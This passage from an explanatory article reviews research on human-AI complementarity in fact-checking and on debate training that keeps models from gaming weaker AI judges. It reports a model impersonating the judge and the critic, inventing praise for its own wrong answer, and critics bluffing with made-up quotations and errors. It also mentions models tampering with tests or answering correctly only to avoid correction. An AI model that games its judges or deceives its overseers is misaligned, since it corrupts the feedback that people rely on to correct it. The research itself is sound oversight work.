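| AI alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| People alone | 640 | 150 | 790 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 760 | 150 | 910 |

People are much less accurate than the AI overall, but the mix still beats either alone because people are more accurate than the AI on the 200 sentences they receive. If they got only 100 of those right, the mix would score 860, and it would be better to have the AI rate every sentence. The AI's confidence also has to track its accuracy. If the AI were right 88% of the time whether or not it was confident, giving people 200 of its sentences would help only if they got more than 88% of them right.

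In the real experiment, the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Individual human ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority ratings 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). With a confidence threshold of 62%, people labelled 280 sentences. They got 71.3% of these right, compared with 60.5% for the AI, and overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The improvement over the AI alone was statistically significant but amounts to only about 30 more correct labels.

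The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, so the threshold may work less well on new ones. A more serious limit for safety is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. By the reported figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences that people never saw, so even perfect human raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

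### Which kind of help works?

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people judge the 280 sentences it was unsure about, even though people were better than the AI at judging them. They recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The tenth saw a short debate consisting of two AI fact-checks, one for the sentence's accuracy and one against it.

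The researchers wanted to know whether raters trusted the AI the right amount. Over-reliance means trusting the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means failing to use its help when it is right. To measure over-reliance, the researchers took the sentences on which the AI's verdict was wrong and checked whether raters did worse with its help than without it.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
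|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and chosen quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% follows from the other figures in that row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right, but they lost most of that gain by following it when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on the verdict when they saw it with only the AI's confidence, even though that confidence was never above 62% on these sentences. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant harmful effect.

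Warnings didn't prevent over-reliance either. The instructions told raters that the AI was still learning and could make mistakes, and the display also warned that the AI's information could be misleading. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but they still over-relied on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict.

Quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared nine forms of help with the unassisted group. If none worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The result is still plausible, because the AI may find useful sources even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them, and a rater who sees only the sources can reach a better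 one.

Every form of help also made raters slower. They were slowest when given only search results, which did not make them significantly more accurate, so the useful part of the AI's work seems to have been choosing the relevant quotations.

### What happened when raters had more practice?

To combine hybridisation with assistance, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Majority ratings were now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This is the best result in the study, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the quotations. The researchers compared these ratings with unassisted ratings from the first experiment, and many raters could have gained experience in between. They acknowledge that practice may explain part of the improvement.

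They then ran new assisted and unassisted groups at the same time, using more experienced raters. Individual unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Hybridisation still helped, bringing overall accuracy to 90.3%, but showing raters the quotations raised this only to 90.5%. The difference in human accuracy between the two groups was not significant.

Some help now made raters less accurate. On the sentences that the AI was unsure about, individual raters were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% when they saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence. Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity changes over time, and that developers would have to keep adapting the help as raters improve. They suggest building assistants that teach raters to judge better.

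Developers can adapt the help AI gives raters only if they can measure whether it works. To do that, they need reference labels that are more reliable than the ratings they are testing. Jain and colleagues expect these labels to become harder to obtain as AI improves, and say they may already be unavailable for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

The small advantage over AI alone discouraged some of the team, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, but Rishub Jain thought they had much more to explore. He has since left DeepMind and co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that works on complementarity. He also led two follow-up studies on a wider range of tasks.

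*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. The AI scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% when combined with human judgments (hybridisation), a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was little to gain from combining them. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence predicted whether its answer was right no better than chance, so a rule based on confidence couldn't pick out the cases that people should check.

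In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues reported a larger potential gain from combining human and AI judgments in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which an AI might be lying. Majority ratings from unassisted people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. Accuracy would be 78.0% if the right answer were chosen every time either the majority or Sonnet gave it.

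They tested rules on 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings, and none consistently came close to this. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, its accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate.

Assistance also made it harder to benefit from the differences between people and AI, because people became less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw up to three of its possible answers with reasons. The researchers had shuffled the answers and hidden the AI's confidence to discourage people from following its top answer. In another test, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. With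 this help, human accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the decline. Overall human accuracy changed by about two points or less, because people did better on questions the AI got right. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss that people were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes. Neither follow-up tested quotations without a suggested answer, so they don't contradict the most promising result from the fact-checking study.

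### Will people still be needed?

If AI keeps improving, there may eventually be no group of cases that people judge better than AI does. Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved even if AI becomes more accurate overall. A system that combines people and AI might be harder to exploit, since a trick that fools an AI may not fool a person. An AI rater could also deliberately sabotage the ratings. People are also the source of information about human values, which change over time.

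A commenter on the team's 2024 post questioned the last point, arguing that if an AI could accurately predict what a committee of people would say about a proposal, it could use the prediction and the committee would not need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this objection. They said that people must still confirm whether they endorse what the AI proposes, perhaps after deliberation and with AI help. Otherwise, an AI's prediction of human approval could be wrong without anyone finding out.

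### The debate judge as an assisted rater

The fact-checking study offers some support for giving an AI an opponent. Raters over-relied on a single AI write-up with reasoning and a verdict, but not on a pair of write-ups with opposite verdicts. However, when the AI was right, raters who saw both write-ups did no better than unassisted raters. They may have ignored the arguments, as some judges did in the 2022 one-turn reading study.

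The debate was also a weak version of the method. Nobody had trained the AI to argue for both sides, and neither side could respond to the other. Raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest form of help. They could search the web themselves, so the AI had no information they couldn't obtain. Debate has often failed to help under that condition. The result is therefore weak evidence about debates in which the judge can't look up the answer.

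More importantly, a trained debater would be rewarded for persuading the judge, whereas the researchers had trained the assistant to imitate careful fact-checkers. People still followed the assistant when it was wrong, and a debater would have an incentive to exploit that tendency. It could also choose only quotations that supported its side. Showing raters quotations did no measurable harm in the fact-checking study, but the AI that chose them had not been trained to win a debate.

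Developers could test whether an opponent makes up for such omissions by letting each side show the judge only quotations, with no arguments or verdicts, much as debaters in the 2018 image game showed only pixels. This might work for disputes about facts, but it would help much less with a long proof or a computer program, where a judge may need the opponent to explain why a step is wrong.

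## Does training models to debate stop them from gaming a weaker judge?

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported that debate training made a Google DeepMind model much less prone to gaming a weaker judge on mathematics problems, but only when they kept the critiques short. In a parallel experiment by other researchers, critics learned to exploit the judge, and a third group found no measurable benefit from making the critic better at winning.

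Debate needs to be tested in training because experiments that only prompt models, like DeepMind's in 2024, can miss reward hacking. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that fools the judge. This would barely change the results of an experiment with 1,000 questions. In reinforcement learning, however, the trick earns a high reward whenever it appears, so the model uses it more often, and it may eventually appear in nearly every answer.

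### Earlier attempts to train debaters

In a 2023 progress update, Ansh Radhakrishnan described his early attempt to train models to debate at the AI company Anthropic. The models debated the science-fiction reading questions used in other debate studies, but the training did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

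That 2024 paper, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, was the first to report a gain. They trained a small open model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to debate stories that the judge could not read. At each turn the model wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate after each speech, recorded the judge's final confidence in that side, and trained the model to prefer the more convincing speech. They had trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts from earlier experiments.

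Training models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a consultant, which argued without an opponent, did not raise it. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before this training. The trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from the first. Debaters that did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues took this as a sign that consultants were learning what fooled one particular judge.

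They also tested why debate did better than consultancy:

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows came from hearing both sides and comparing them directly. At most two came from letting the debaters respond to each other, and some of that gain may come from their different training.

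Each debater in this study had to defend an assigned answer. The study could therefore show whether training improved the judge's verdicts, but not whether a model could learn from those verdicts to give better answers of its own.

### The set-up of the 2026 study

Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a model to solve mathematics problems with three different sources of reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model acts as the judge and its verdict is the reward. Their debate method also used a model as the judge, but added a critic. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with a known correct one. RLVR served as a rough upper limit because a judge can't be more accurate than the known answers.

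The same model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, the critic. It was a "Gemini 2.5 Flash-class" model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers did not train. Each debate worked as follows:

1. Alice reasons in private, then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique of up to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
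3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. If she wins six votes out of eight, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Going over the word limit reduced the reward. In the baseline without debate, the judge read Alice's solution alone.

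To train both roles at once, the researchers picked one turn at random, kept everything before it fixed, and had the model write several versions of that turn. The model then learned from the versions that received higher rewards. About half of the training therefore went to solutions and half to critiques. Because training two players at once is less stable, the researchers also made each update smaller by using a quarter of the baseline's learning rate.

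The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Half were for training and half for testing. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The model being trained began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues had the right answers but used them as rewards only in the RLVR run. In the other runs, they used the answers to check the judge's verdicts.

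The team explains in its post about the study that it keeps only Alice's first response once training is over. Bob's role is to make the reward more accurate, and the team compares him to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues his side whether or not it is right. Bob may even lie, as long as Alice learns to give correct answers. This goal is less ambitious than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that training would make both agents honest.

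### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

As with open consultancy in 2024, a judge can have high accuracy and still be useless for training. Suppose Alice gets 70 problems right and 30 wrong, and the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 29 of the wrong ones. The judge is 70% accurate, but it accepts almost every answer.

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. The formula uses the numbers of right answers accepted (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers accepted (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

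MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the judge in the example, this gives:

(69 × 1 − 29 × 1) / √(98 × 70 × 30 × 2) = 40 / 641.6 ≈ 0.06

A judge that accepted 49 of the 70 right answers and rejected 21 of the 30 wrong ones would also be 70% accurate, but its MCC would be about 0.37.

The researchers defined reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. But MCC could also fall because Alice improves and her remaining mistakes are subtler and harder for any judge to catch. The evidence for reward hacking is much stronger if her reward also rises while her accuracy falls.

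### What debate changed

All of this happened in the baseline. The judge's MCC fell steadily, Alice's reward kept rising, and her accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. The peak was also slightly higher:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | Bottom of 95% range | Training runs |
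|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Checked answers (RLVR) | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

The researchers report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. Scores were 72.6 with the judge alone, 74.7 with debate and 77.3 with checked answers, so debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap.

That percentage is much less certain than it sounds, because both gaps are small and the larger one depends on a single RLVR run. If the true peak for checked answers were at the bottom of its range, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The team calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but acknowledged that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

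The more useful result is that debate kept accuracy from falling. Developers could avoid the drop in the baseline by stopping training when accuracy peaks, but they need correct answers to know when that is. If they had those answers, they could use them as the reward and would not need a judge. Without them, they would see only Alice's reward, which kept rising in the baseline as her answers got worse.

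The researchers also checked for cycling, which Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018, where agents lose old skills as they learn new ones. They had Alice and Bob each play against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither changed consistently, and the team saw no clear sign of cycling.

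### How the model fooled the judge without an opponent

In the baseline, Alice learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, who was not taking part. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it began to repeat her steps instead of checking them.

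In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, in order, to the top of a pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns that the secretary has typed letter 8, and has to work out how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that any of the first seven letters might still be in the pile, which gives 2^7 = 128 combinations, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 might arrive after the secretary had typed some of the others. Including those cases gives 704 possible orders.

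After her solution, Alice made up remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge praised her logic. She called it an "Easy win" and wrote several times about being rewarded. The judge accepted 128.

The researchers did not see these habits in the debate runs, though Alice still took shortcuts. In one debate, she had to find the smallest value of an expression. She calculated a lower limit for part of it and assumed that part could reach the limit. Bob pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that no allowed numbers produce that value. The judge checked his argument and ruled against Alice. In another debate, her answer was correct, but Bob accused her of mishandling a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection.

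### Could something simpler have worked?

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of helping the judge without a critic. In one, the judge picked whichever of Alice's two solutions it preferred. Alice learned to exploit this faster than in the ordinary baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

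In preliminary tests, the team also used an existing model as the critic, without training it alongside Alice. This did no better than the baseline, and neither did debates that allowed a draw. The team concluded that training the critic was essential. It describes these tests in much less detail than the main experiment, so they are weaker evidence.

Training on more problems probably won't prevent reward hacking either. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model exploited the judge sooner. But reward gains from training with the judge carried over to new problems better than gains from training with checked answers. They attribute this to tricks such as impersonating the judge, which work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable problems could teach a model habits that it then uses everywhere.

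### A weaker judge and a third turn

To test a judge less able to check the work itself, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. In the baseline, Alice began exploiting this judge even sooner. Adding Bob slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting Alice reply to Bob slowed it further. With this third turn, Alice was almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and two turns.

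This is better evidence for longer debates than the earlier experiments with untrained debaters, in which extra turns usually made no difference to judges. The benefit seems to depend on the judge needing help, since preliminary tests with the normal judge showed no advantage from a third turn.

Bob mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the question, and used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. He easily swayed the judge in two-turn debates. In three-turn debates, Alice could reply, and she also used bold and capitals and accused Bob in turn. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these debates, so the exchange helped, although neither side argued as the designers had hoped.

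### Telling the debaters to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told the players to deceive the judge, to test whether the rewards would still work. They told Alice to hide a subtle mistake that made her final answer wrong. In some runs with the weakened judge, they told Bob to make the judge reach the wrong verdict.

At first Alice followed her instructions to give wrong answers, though not always skilfully. In one case she wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. As training continued, she ignored the instructions and solved the problems, unsurprisingly, because a correct answer was the easier way to win. Her accuracy rose to about the same peak as with ordinary instructions. The baseline also learned to ignore the bad instructions, so the reward explains this result more than debate does. As before, the judge stayed reliable for longer with debate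 than with the baseline.

Bob did not become honest. With the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing him. Alice's accuracy improved anyway.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A prompt is a temporary instruction that conflicts with the reward from the beginning. Training might have much less effect on a model that already had a harmful goal and gave correct answers to avoid correction.

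### Why critics need word limits

In preliminary runs without word limits, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. According to the team's post, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she gets about the same reward for right and wrong answers, so training does not steer her towards the right ones.

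The team thinks that, with current models and rules, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. Bob has a natural advantage because he sees Alice's solution before writing his critique, while she has to prepare for anything he might say.

Word limits of up to 150 kept the game balanced, but they also prevent Bob from fully explaining a complicated error. At 150 words he was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. A short critique may be enough for a competition problem, where one wrong step can decide the answer, but a flaw in a long research project might take several pages to explain. The study doesn't show how to allow longer critiques without also letting Bob overwhelm the judge.

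Better instructions would probably not be enough. In most runs, the researchers told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirmed correct solutions, and in one run they told him only to make the strongest case against Alice. He often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did under either set of instructions, because conceding earned him less.

The researchers also trained Bob against a fixed version of Alice, using the correct answers to calculate his reward. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suggests that the judge's votes may have been too random to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Bob's difficulty persuading the judge resembles the logic failures of 2024, when judges ruled against debaters who had found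 the exact flaw.

### What mathematics leaves out

The judge decided only whether Alice's final answer was correct, which removed some of debate's theoretical advantage. In the theory, an opponent points to one false step and the judge checks it. But a solution with a false step can still reach the right answer. A judge who accepts Bob's objection may therefore have to solve the whole problem again to decide who wins, which a weak judge struggles to do. Because only the final answer was judged, a model that reached correct answers through bad reasoning would also have counted as a success.

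Mathematics problems also have definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones on subjective questions, where flattery and confident language may have more influence. Developers most need judges for these questions because no program can check the answers.

The difference in ability was also small. At its peak, the debate-trained model solved 74.7% of the test problems, compared with the judge's 66.7%. Alice, Bob and the judge all came from the same family of models. This setup resembles the future the team expects, in which each generation of AI supervises the next, much more than it resembles a person supervising a superhuman AI.

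Finally, debate training was more complicated and took more steps to reach its peak. It was slower partly because only half of the training went into Alice's solutions. The two roles may also have interfered with each other, since one model had to learn both.

### Why did critics exploit the judge in another experiment?

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with parallel work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge, which increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic attacked every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then reversed itself in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

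In both studies, training with debate improved the solutions, but the critic also learned to bluster. DeepMind's judge remained about as reliable as before, while the other study's judge became less reliable.

Part of that difference may come from how the researchers measured reliability. The parallel study reported the share of verdicts that were correct, which can fall even as the judge becomes more useful for training. In this invented example, Alice again has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones:

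| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 80% | 69% |
| Judge with a harsh critic | 40% | 10% | 55% |

The harsh critic makes the judge less accurate. But right answers are now four times as likely as wrong ones to earn a reward, when before they were only slightly more likely. This could explain how solutions kept improving while the judge rejected more and more of the good ones. Training would stop improving the solutions if the critic became so persuasive that it won every time.

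Kenton and colleagues offer a different explanation. The other team's model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of its easier problems before training, and judging them was easy too. They think this led the other team to weaken the model artificially by limiting its responses to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so both Alice and Bob still had something to learn.

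How often Alice is correct plausibly matters because, if nearly all her solutions are correct, Bob can seldom win by finding a real mistake and has to mislead the judge instead. In DeepMind's runs, about a quarter of her solutions were still wrong at the peak, which left him plenty of real mistakes to find. If so, debate would get harder to control as it succeeds, because each improvement in Alice leaves Bob with fewer honest ways to win.

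Two other differences, critique length and judge strength, seem at least as important. The parallel study's limit of 768 tokens allows a critique of several hundred words, compared with DeepMind's maximum of 150, and DeepMind's own critics took over when they had no limit. The parallel study's weaker judge was a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced it with a copy of the debating model, the same behaviour appeared more slowly and was less extreme. DeepMind's critics also bluffed much more when the team weakened the judge, even with word limits and hard problems, so problem difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, and the parallel results come from a single random seed for each version.

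Changing the rules might help, but a game can fail even under rules designed to promote honesty. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning with language models to test a prover-estimator game. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the work as a study of misaligned incentives.

### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, questioned whether debate works because two improving players compete. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues imitated training by sampling many responses and selecting the most successful ones. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver used the best of ten solutions,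 the critic used the best of ten critiques, or both.

This let the researchers strengthen one player while leaving the other unchanged. It cost about $500 per problem in calls to the debating model, so the main experiments covered only 28 problems across programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic removed this effect. A further reply helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs. Extending the solver's thinking to the length of a full debate did not produce the same gains on programming or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

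Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy. An ordinary critic provided nearly all of the benefit, much as Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement provided most of the benefit in untrained debates. This seems to contradict DeepMind's conclusion that training the critic is essential.

There are several possible reasons. Selecting from 50 critiques can only find arguments that the model already makes fairly often, whereas reinforcement learning can gradually discover new ones. Selection also works on one problem at a time, so it can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on some problems and uses on all of them. Impersonating the judge was that kind of trick in DeepMind's baseline. An ordinary critic might also be good enough until the solver has learned to beat it. Gould and colleagues suggest this, and say they may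 not have pushed the solver hard enough to see the benefit of a better critic.

They also describe their result as inconclusive, because the method becomes too noisy to detect small gains as the selection gets stricter. Unlike DeepMind's critics, their debaters could not reason in private before arguing, so a critic would sometimes list several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it.

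A direct test would be to train Alice against a fixed critic for as long as DeepMind trained her against an improving one, keeping everything else the same. If the fixed critic did as well, developers could avoid most of the cost of training two players, and Bob would have no chance to learn how to manipulate the judge. DeepMind's preliminary tests suggest that the fixed critic would do worse, but the team hasn't published enough about them for readers to be sure.

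### Has Google used debate to train Gemini?

Neither DeepMind's paper nor the team's post reports using debate to train any released Gemini model. Both describe research runs on a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples. The training problems and the reinforcement-learning algorithm are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

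The post explains why the team thinks a developer would want the method. The team expects AI companies to use current models as judges when they train the next ones, because a single task attempt can run to millions of tokens, far too many for a person to review quickly. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of judging individual answers. The team hopes that more accurate rewards would also prevent wider misalignment. For example, a coding model that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might learn a general habit of ignoring what its users want.

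The team plans to work next on tasks without clear answers and on reducing manipulation by the critic. To measure success on such tasks, it suggests training with smaller models and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the correct answers. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that fool both models.
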